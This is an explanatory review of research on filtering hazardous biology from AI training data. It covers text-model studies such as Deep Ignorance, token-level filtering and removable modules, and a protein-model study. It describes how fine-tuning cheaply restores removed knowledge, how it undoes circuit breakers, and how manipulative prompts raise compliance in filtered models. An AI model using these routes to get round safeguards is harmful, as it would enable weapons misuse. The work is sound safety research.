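| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the options visible, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice tests. Training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model's scores by about two points, leaving a ten-point gap between them.

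Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter appears to improve the average score, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues report two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%, so differences of a point or two in the average probably mean very little.

### Putting the knowledge back

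To test how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the stand-in papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models' WMDP scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing when a chosen subject comes up. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. But fine-tuning on the stand-in papers quickly undid circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which someone might do with no bad intentions, also undid it but didn't change the filtered models' WMDP scores. They conclude that filtering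 withstands more than ten times as much tampering as earlier safeguards.

Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's announcement, saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That overstates the result, because further training did raise the scores. In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the models resist tampering, meaning that a filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one after that training.

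Deep Ignorance also acknowledges that 10,000 steps isn't many. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, so the paper predicts that the main obstacle will be finding good data. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its papers and tests, and genuinely dangerous material might be much harder to put together.

### What the filter removed by mistake

On 30,330 test documents, the keyword list had 98% recall but only 44.0% precision. O'Brien and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but we can calculate it from these figures and the size of each group. The list flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless documents, or 69%.

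The list's false-positive rate is high partly because of how the researchers built the test set. It includes about 7,700 web pages, all of which the list had already flagged, so every harmless one counts as a mistake. Without those pages, the rate is still about 53%. The remaining harmless documents were mostly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them, so the list would probably reject around half of ordinary biology papers.

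The same web pages also inflate the measured recall. The list had flagged every web page in the test set, so it can't have missed any of the hazardous ones there. We therefore don't know how much hazardous material it missed on the ordinary web, where people may use less technical language than in scientific papers.

The paper gives no precision or recall for the classifier. The researchers didn't measure either stage on the actual training data, because they would have had to label a large amount of it. They did print 12 randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed from the final-stage data. Some were at least close to the target, such as a study of patients with hepatitis B. Others had nothing to do with it:

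- a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short;
- a news report on oil prices during the pandemic;
- a programmer's question about how to protect software from reverse engineering.

Both stages had flagged all of these documents. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and that most of what they removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was probably harmless. But 12 documents are far too few to estimate a rate, and reviewing 1,000 would have cost little compared with the project's $476,000 computing contract.

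The researchers released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out as a precaution. This seems a little overcautious, since the material is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

### Removing too much on purpose

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove some harmless text rather than risk missing hazardous text. On a video platform, the same choice would hurt everyone whose upload was wrongly blocked.

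A model, by contrast, can still learn how antibodies work if the filter removes one of ten good explanations. The harm from wrongly blocking uploads grows roughly in proportion to the number of mistakes, but wrongly removing training documents may do almost no harm until too few remain on a subject.

O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage to general ability, and they came to think that removing too little is the more common problem.

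However, the tests in Deep Ignorance were not well suited to finding the damage. To check whether knowledge of harmless biology had survived, the paper used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. It left out the virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap heavily with WMDP. The overall MMLU score includes those two subjects, but they are only 2 of 57, so a model could forget most of its virology with little effect on the total. The paper doesn't separately measure this loss, which would matter a great deal to a vaccine researcher.

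O'Brien and colleagues accept that the removals may have effects that standard tests don't detect. They regard imprecision as an engineering problem that developers can solve, not an inherent limit of filtering. One of their results supports this. When they used the classifier on all the data, so that it could keep harmless documents in the main stage of pretraining as well, the model scored 35.3% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP and 25.7% with the options hidden. These scores are about as low as those with the strong and weak filters.

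Deep Ignorance also describes a model trained with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.0105. That filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the keyword list alone. If this model had as little hazardous biology knowledge as the other filtered models, most of the over-removal was unnecessary. The model was released, but the main tests did not include it.

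### The filter and the test share a source

The filter's keyword list came from the papers that accompany the WMDP test, and experts had used some of those papers to write the questions. The low WMDP scores therefore show that the filter removes knowledge resembling its labelled examples, but not that it would catch a dangerous subject missing from those examples.

The overlap matters less because the filter is broad. Its list removes one document in twelve, so it can't have targeted only the subjects of WMDP's 1,273 questions, and it probably removed much related knowledge that WMDP doesn't test. The overlap also made the fine-tuning test harder for the filter to pass, because the filtered models trained on the papers behind the questions. They still did worse than the unfiltered model. But neither point is a substitute for a test with new questions on subjects outside the labelled papers.

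A real developer would also have to decide which knowledge is too dangerous to keep. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided this problem by taking WMDP as their target. They note that attempts to define what is too dangerous usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

One of the researchers' unsuccessful experiments raises a further doubt about the WMDP test. They had a language model write false versions of the stand-in papers and mixed these into the final stage of training, expecting that a model that had learned the wrong facts would be harder to correct. The false papers didn't make filtering work better overall, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. If false biology can raise a WMDP score, a small change in the score is weak evidence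 of what a model knows.

### Small models and the open-book test

The models were small and knew relatively little. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it got about half of the full WMDP biology test right. It scored 43% once the guessable questions were removed, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65%. Today's best open-weight models are far more capable than either and might work out some of the missing facts from the biology the filter leaves in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that finer-grained filtering became more effective as models grew, but its largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

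To measure how well a filtered model can use information in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 stand-in papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but easy to answer with the abstract.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but every combination of defenses failed when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

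O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote, as a partial defence, that if dangerous information is easy to find with a search tool, a person can search for it directly, so the model adds little. This argument was more convincing when people mostly used AI as a chatbot. An agent can now search for hours, compare what it finds and help carry out the work, so it may add a great deal even if every document is public.

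O'Brien has changed his mind about this. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. He can program, but he still gets enormous help from the AI agents that run his experiments.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use the open-book result by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use research, but only for users it trusts. Vaccine researchers would regain access to the knowledge without a second training run.

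### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour. Teams led by Maini and by Li had removed toxic or other harmful text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 for no useful help to 1 for full compliance.

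| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| One type of manipulative prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 0.54–0.55 | 0.56–0.57 |

The filtered model behaved better than the unfiltered model when nobody was trying to manipulate it, but did worse against one type of manipulative prompt. Fine-tuning made both models about equally compliant.

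O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model doesn't need precise information to be toxic or to go along with a request. It can pick up the general style from a few examples, even if it saw none in pretraining. A laboratory procedure consists of particular facts that come from a small part of the training data, and a model that never saw them can't easily produce them. Maini's and Li's teams had speculated that models need some exposure to harmful material to recognise and resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be true of behaviour but not of scientific knowledge.

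This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The two experiments also used different model sizes, filters and tests, so these could explain the results instead of the type of material. The distinction may also be hard to apply in areas such as cyberattacks, where a model needs both specific facts and general programming skill.

### Is filtering worth its cost?

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company decided against relying on filtering to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific material had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. A stronger filter would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with online tools.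 Anthropic preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, which it can update when people find new ways around them.

O'Brien replied in an online forum that this was hard to assess without more detail. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, whether it had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and how much harmless knowledge the models had lost. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the text it removed. In his team's work, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

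He also suggested training one filtered model and then training a copy further on the removed material, as a cheaper way to give trusted users a fuller model.

Another participant in the discussion argued that even a perfect filter would be redundant. A model could still find dangerous knowledge by searching and reasoning, so the developer would need another safeguard to stop it from misusing those abilities, and that safeguard would make the filter unnecessary. This objection is reasonable for a company that controls access to its model, but it assumes that the other safeguard works nearly every time. A filter could still limit the damage when someone gets past that safeguard or steals the model.

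For open-weight models, the choice is different because users can remove the other safeguards. O'Brien still thinks filtering has a place there, but in autumn 2026 he wrote that his paper may have made filtering look better than it is. He worries that companies will treat it as a complete solution. He wants open-weight developers to invest in making models that cannot learn dangerous material or reason about it when it is provided. He expects this to be very difficult.

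## Anthropic's weapons filter and token-level filtering: what labelling errors cost

O'Brien and colleagues couldn't say how much hazardous text their filter had missed on the ordinary web. Two other projects give a better idea of how a filter's mistakes affect the finished model. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared several classifiers for weapons material, and the one with the best test score made their filter worse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford deliberately added errors to a filter's labels. Even a few made the filter much less effective, though a filter that removes far too much can still work with poor labels. Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by confining hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

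### Anthropic's classifiers

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues described a filter for material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of recognising it:

- **Fine-tuned classifier:** a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- **Prompted classifier:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written rules about what to flag. They tried two sets of rules.
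- **Model comparison:** two versions of a language model, one of which has seen weapons material. If that version finds a document much easier to predict, the document is probably about weapons.
- **Word statistics:** a simple program that learns which words and word pairs are typical of harmful text.
- **Name list:** a count of how densely a document mentions certain weapons-related names.

Anthropic's researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, written by a version of the model without the usual refusals. The prompted classifier scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. The researchers didn't score the name list because they had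 designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the entire training corpus would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for the main scan. They tested it alone, with the name list also flagging documents, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

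The name list made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the same documents. The prompted second step made the filter worse, and models trained on data filtered with it did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter.

### Why the best score didn't make the best filter

Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones they used for scoring. A synthetic answer to an exam question is either about weapons or not, but a web corpus also contains mixed documents, such as toxicology reviews with one worrying paragraph and long forum threads that drift in and out of the subject. The researchers add that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn from examples to tell harmful text from harmless text.

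The way the two classifiers worked together may also have weakened the combined filter. A second step normally rechecks only what the first flagged, so it can't find anything the first missed. It can spare harmless documents, but each hazardous document it wrongly clears goes back into the training data. This doesn't explain why the models' scores rose slightly, which may have been noise or an effect of the documents that replaced the removed ones.

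The synthetic test should have had an advantage, because its harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions and the researchers also used WMDP to judge the finished models. Yet the wrong classifier scored higher on it. A difference of 0.02 in F1 is small, and a few hundred real documents with expert labels would probably have been a better guide.

The researchers read some of the real documents that the filter flagged and found that these documents matched what they wanted to remove. This is good evidence about the filter's precision, but it can't show how much the filter missed.

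Anthropic's researchers chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At their preferred threshold, the model's accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, although the results for mathematics were noisy.

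The effect is modest, since two thirds of the lead remained. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues don't say what share of the corpus the filter removed, so we can't tell whether the remaining knowledge came from hazardous documents the filter missed or from ordinary science it correctly kept. The second possibility would fit Jerry Wei's later remark that removing only very specific material had little effect.

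### Removing words instead of documents

In experiments published in early 2026, Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge because their models were too small to know much about weapons. They tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. They counted clinical information, virology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health or psychology.

Anthropic and O'Brien's team both removed whole documents, which works badly when a document covers several subjects. One web page in the medical experiments was about growing vegetables in water and mentioned E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter has to either delete the whole page or keep that sentence, while a token filter can remove a few words and leave the rest.

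Such pages are common. About 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens and 37% were more than one tenth medical, which leaves around 40% with a small amount. The researchers' document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. The document filter therefore removed about one harmless token for every medical one, and still missed the medical sentences in other pages.

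The paper tests two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words but doesn't learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical word, so the model never sees it. Removal makes the surrounding text harder to follow, but the model can't pick up medical knowledge from the context.

To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting a text. When both methods raised loss on medical text by the same amount, token filtering consistently raised loss on biology text less.

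The advantage of token removal over document filtering grew with model size. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute.

The 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each doubling of compute cut the loss by 5%, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown, which is almost 13 doublings, would leave the filtered model's loss a little less than twice the unfiltered model's. A 30-fold slowdown would leave it about 29% higher. The ratio also doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, where restoring the medical knowledge took only about nine times as much text after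 token removal as after document filtering.

Still, the models lost a great deal of medical knowledge, scoring close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in more distant subjects. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking produced the answer "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

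Token removal also made it easier to teach a model when to refuse. After training on refusals, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) later used the same stand-in subject with models of up to about a billion parameters. Token filtering again removed more medical knowledge than document filtering, but it also removed more biology knowledge. At the largest size, it raised the loss on medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, and the loss on biology questions 2.3 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi had set up their filters to test a different method, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier comparison, but it isn't independent evidence that token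 filtering offers a better tradeoff.

### How to label a word

People can label a document as medical fairly easily, but labelling millions of separate words would take them far too long. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used one built for Google's Gemma 2 model, and worked in three steps:

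1. They had Claude models describe each feature and decide whether it was medical, then discarded features with unreliable descriptions. This left 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those features responded to it unusually strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that produced any response from a medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. The purpose was to label all of "insert the catheter", for example, and not just the last word.

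This would have taken too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It combines a model that reads left to right with another that reads right to left, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing depending on the words before and after it.

The token classifier made the better filter, even though its F1 on web documents was lower than the document classifier's (0.894 versus 0.941). The two scores aren't comparable because one is calculated over words and the other over documents. A document filter can correctly flag a page and still delete hundreds of harmless words on it.

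More accurate token classifiers did make better filters when the researchers tested several, each set to remove 20% of all tokens. Unlike Anthropic, they measured accuracy on real web pages from the same collection as the training data.

A developer filtering weapons material might not have a tool with enough detailed features for the subject. Rathi and Radford therefore trained token classifiers on cruder labels, giving every word the label of its sentence or document. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, although the gap grew with model size. Rathi and Radford also trained a larger model on labels produced by a very small one. The larger model was more accurate than the small one at classifying tokens, but less accurate at classifying whole documents. These results are encouraging for hazard filters, since biosecurity experts could label documents and leave the finer distinctions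 to the classifier.

### Corrupting the labels on purpose

To find out how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their best classifier's decisions at random, so that medical tokens became harmless and harmless ones became medical. The classifier already disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels. If a is its accuracy and r is the share of decisions flipped, the new error rate is:

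error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With an accuracy of 0.89, flipping 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%.

Small increases like this made the filter substantially less effective, while further errors mattered less and less. This makes sense if the damage depends on how much medical text gets through. In a corpus with a billion medical tokens, raising the share the filter misses from 1% to 5% lets through 50 million tokens instead of 10 million, five times as many. Raising it from 50% to 54% only increases the total from 500 million to 540 million.

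Real labelling errors are rarely random, though. Random errors scatter the missed words across all of medicine, so the model trains on fragments of every topic. A real classifier that doesn't recognise some piece of jargon might miss nearly everything written about one procedure and catch nearly everything else. The model might then learn that procedure in full, even though the classifier's overall error rate could be low.

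The researchers also found that they could use a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it caught almost all the hazardous text, along with a great deal of harmless text. The table gives an invented example, with 10,000 hazardous documents and a million harmless ones on neighbouring subjects.

| | Moderate filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99.9% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 80% |
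| Precision | 15% | 1.2% |
| Hazardous documents kept | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless documents kept | 950,000 | 200,000 |

Almost 99% of what the aggressive filter removes is harmless, so it scores very badly by the usual measures. But it leaves the model 200,000 documents on neighbouring subjects and only 10 hazardous ones. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so a large enough model may learn most of the harmless material from what remains.

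Rathi and Radford found this pattern in models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of poor medical knowledge and good knowledge of everything else. At any given size, however, aggressive filtering also made the models worse in all areas, so the developer has to train a larger model to make up the difference.

Even then, a model may not recover rare knowledge. If a filter removes 80% of harmless documents at random, a common fact about the immune system that appears in 100 documents will almost certainly survive. An obscure result that matters to a few vaccine researchers and appears in only three has a 51% chance of disappearing completely.

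Developers can't easily save money by filtering only the later part of the training data. When the researchers began filtering 40% of the way through training, filtering was about ten times less effective than when they did it from the start. A developer who finds a serious gap in a filter halfway through training therefore can't fully fix the problem by switching to a better filter.

### How many missed documents are too many?

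The argument for aggressive filtering relies on large models learning a lot from a few examples, but they might also learn a lot from the hazardous documents that remain. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn dangerous capabilities "from a small number of samples that slip through filtering". Filtering would then become more effective as models grow, up to a point, and less effective after that. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

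Experiments on smaller models have all had the opposite result. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. But that comparison used accurate labels for all the data, so it didn't test what happens when a filter misses some of the data it should remove.

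In data poisoning, someone plants harmful text in a training set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites evidence that the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, larger models need more accurate filters, because they are usually trained on more data. In the earlier example of a billion documents, a filter with 95% recall missed 5,000 hazardous ones. With ten billion similar documents, it would miss 50,000, and the developer would need 99.5% recall to get back to 5,000.

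The comparison with poisoning may be too pessimistic. Poisoning usually teaches a model one simple habit, which is repeated in every planted document. A dangerous procedure involves many separate facts, and 5,000 stray documents might not cover them all. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly extensive filtering.

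A developer could safely estimate roughly how many documents a filter can miss before a model learns what they contain. It could invent a harmless subject, such as the rules of a fictional sport, and add 10 documents about one rule to the training data, 100 about another and 1,000 about a third, then test the finished model on each rule. This would cost very little if the developer was going to train the model anyway.

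Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help even if a large model could work out what it hadn't learned. The model would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give monitoring software more chances to detect this. Monitoring wouldn't help with open-weight models, which people can run without it.

Glarou and Jaggi propose another use for the documents that a filter removes. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a batch of these documents. This weakened its medical knowledge well beyond what the documents contained, so it may also counteract some of what a model learns from documents the filter missed. In their billion-parameter model, restoring the medical knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after document filtering alone, but this was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the amount used in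 pretraining.

### Putting the knowledge where the developer can delete it

Shilov and colleagues tried to make missed labels matter less. They trained the model on everything, including the unwanted subject, but set aside a small group of parameters for that subject and deleted them afterward. During training, the rules depended on the label:

| Label | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | Updates only the removable parameters |
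| Harmless | Works with the removable parameters switched off |
| Uncertain or missing | Trains normally, with all parameters |

Training on the labelled examples makes the model use the removable parameters for the unwanted subject. When the model is then trained on an unlabelled text on the same subject, it already relies on those parameters, so most of what it learns goes there too. The researchers call this absorption. They checked it by measuring how much different parameters changed in response to unlabelled text, and found that the removable ones changed most.

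Their first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured leakage, the share of this unlabelled text that in effect reached the permanent parameters. In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. With a filter, leakage would be 1, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

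Leakage in the largest model (64 million parameters) stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models. But Spanish and English are easy to tell apart. Dangerous and ordinary virology share most of their vocabulary, so a model might not separate them nearly as well.

In a second, harder test, they trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Removable parameters took out more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The model needed about 5 or 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. The loss of efficiency was greater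 in the story experiment, where the model's English at the end of training was about as good as a filtered model's after 80% of training.

Roland and colleagues tested a similar method on more realistic subjects. Their 800-million-parameter model had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. When every document was labelled, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering.

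They then hid half the labels and calculated what share of an ordinary model's training would be needed to match each resulting model at predicting text on the removed subjects. The share was 85% with filtering and 60% with removable modules, so the modules clearly worked better when labels were missing. Even 60% seems high, probably in part because learning ordinary English helps a model predict a virology paper even if it has learned no virology. Roland and colleagues make a similar point about why small filtered models do fairly well on subjects they were not trained on.

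A developer can look for labelling errors by comparing a model with and without the removed knowledge. Removable modules would also greatly reduce the compute this takes, because one training run with four modules produces 16 versions of the model. These include a full model for trusted users, although the developer would have to protect it from theft.

Nobody seems to have used this method in a released model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the work with Roland's team, says the company hasn't applied it to any production models and may never do so. The researchers don't know how later training would affect the separation, and they measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they can help with a real task.

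Both methods also require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues instead started with finished models that contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They added new experts, trained the model to use them for hazardous subjects, then deleted them and applied an unlearning method to what was left. In a 35-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 32.4% on WMDP's biology questions and from 82.4% to 77.2% on MMLU.

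After further training on ordinary instructions, the biology score rose only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model that had gone through unlearning alone. However, Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back before this training and removed them again afterward. A developer can do that, but people who download the public model don't have those experts, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist their fine-tuning. The researchers also didn't test what happens when labels are missing.

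Most of the models' measured loss of harmless knowledge was in biology and health. Ten subjects in these fields make up 15% of the MMLU questions, but they accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop in score across the three models tested after the removal of hazardous biology. Anthropic raises the same problem for both filters and removable modules, warning that some dual-use knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

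## Protein models trained without viral sequences

Labelling errors weaken text filters, but it is hard to know how well a filter would work without them, because nobody has accurate labels for all the hazardous text on the web. Labels are much more accurate for the data behind some biological models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from. A developer can remove viral proteins by their labels and then find unlabelled relatives by comparing sequences, much as Content ID compares recordings.

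In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that filtering out viral sequences made their models noticeably worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected predictions for other proteins. They could then undo the filter's effect with less than $80 worth of computing, so accurate removal isn't enough to make a filter durable.

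### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* describes the usual training method, in which the software hides some of the letters and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To predict well, the model has to learn which positions can vary and which rarely change, often because a change there would stop the protein from working.

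Biologists use protein models to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, or to design new proteins. The same abilities could help someone modify a dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models openly, so they can't rely on refusals or monitoring, and leaving viral sequences out of the training data has become the standard precaution.

### Finding relatives without a viral label

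Maiwald and colleagues started with a public collection of almost 50 million protein sequences and removed four nested sets.

| Removed from the training data | Sequences | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
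| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Even these labels needed some correction. When the researchers defined a narrower test group of especially dangerous viruses, nine entries on government control lists had no automatic match in the database. Three viruses that cause disease in people had no human host on record.

The first row includes about 1.9 million proteins that resemble viral ones but have no viral label. Bacteria, for example, often carry DNA from viruses that infected their ancestors, and a database may list the resulting proteins under the bacterium. A label-based filter would miss these proteins, just as a text-matching filter misses a paraphrase.

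To find these relatives, the researchers lined up each viral protein with the others in the collection and counted the positions where both had the same amino acid. They removed a protein if at least 30% of the positions matched over most of its length. Such a low threshold works because proteins with a common ancestor keep traces of its sequence. By contrast, someone who paraphrases a recipe can replace nearly every word. The search can still miss very distant relatives, which can fold into similar shapes with less than 30% of their sequence in common.

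As with Content ID, a correct match can still lead to the wrong decision. The labels show whether a protein comes from a virus but not whether it is dangerous, which is harder to judge. The filter therefore removes all viral sequences, including many from viruses that infect only bacteria.

### What the models lost

The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and gave them three tests:

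- **Hidden letters:** how well the model predicts missing amino acids in proteins it hasn't seen.
- **Mutation effects:** how closely the model's ranking of mutations agrees with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.
- **Contacts:** how well software can use the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

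They measured the first by the model's loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid. If filtering raises the loss by d, it multiplies the typical probability (the geometric mean of p) by e^(−d).

The table shows how filtering changed the results on viral proteins. The second column gives the additional loss from also removing the unlabelled relatives.

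| Parameters | Increase in loss, viral proteins removed | Further increase, relatives also removed | Change in mutation score, viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.001 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, removing the labelled proteins lowered the typical probability of the correct amino acid by about 16%, and removing their relatives too lowered it by about 23%. Removing the relatives made almost no difference to the smallest models. Larger models seem to be better at learning about viruses from proteins that resemble viral ones, so searching for relatives becomes more valuable as models grow.

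The mutation scores fell clearly in only the two largest models. Contact predictions for viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model.

On non-viral proteins, removing the labelled viruses changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size and left the mutation scores almost the same. Contact predictions improved slightly in the largest model. This method separated hazardous from ordinary biology much more cleanly than any of the text filters did.

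The broadest filter could still have done some damage that the average doesn't show. The 1.9 million relatives make up about 4% of the non-viral proteins, so a random test sample of 3,000 would contain only about 120 similar proteins. If the loss on those rose by 0.1, the overall average would rise by 0.004, which is within the small differences the researchers observed. A biologist who studies those bacterial proteins might notice such damage, and a separate test on those proteins would show whether there is any.

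The narrowest filter was surprisingly effective. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

### Most of the effect came from one family

Among virus families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss when the researchers removed all labelled viral proteins from the largest model's training data. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. The score fell by an average of 0.342 across six sets of laboratory measurements, compared with 0.018 across nine sets for influenza's family.

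The average drop of 0.124 does not represent most viruses well. The six retrovirus sets account for more than half of the total drop across all 31 viral sets. Another family accounts for almost a quarter, but it has only three sets, so its true change could be close to zero. The remaining 22 sets fell by an average of about 0.04.

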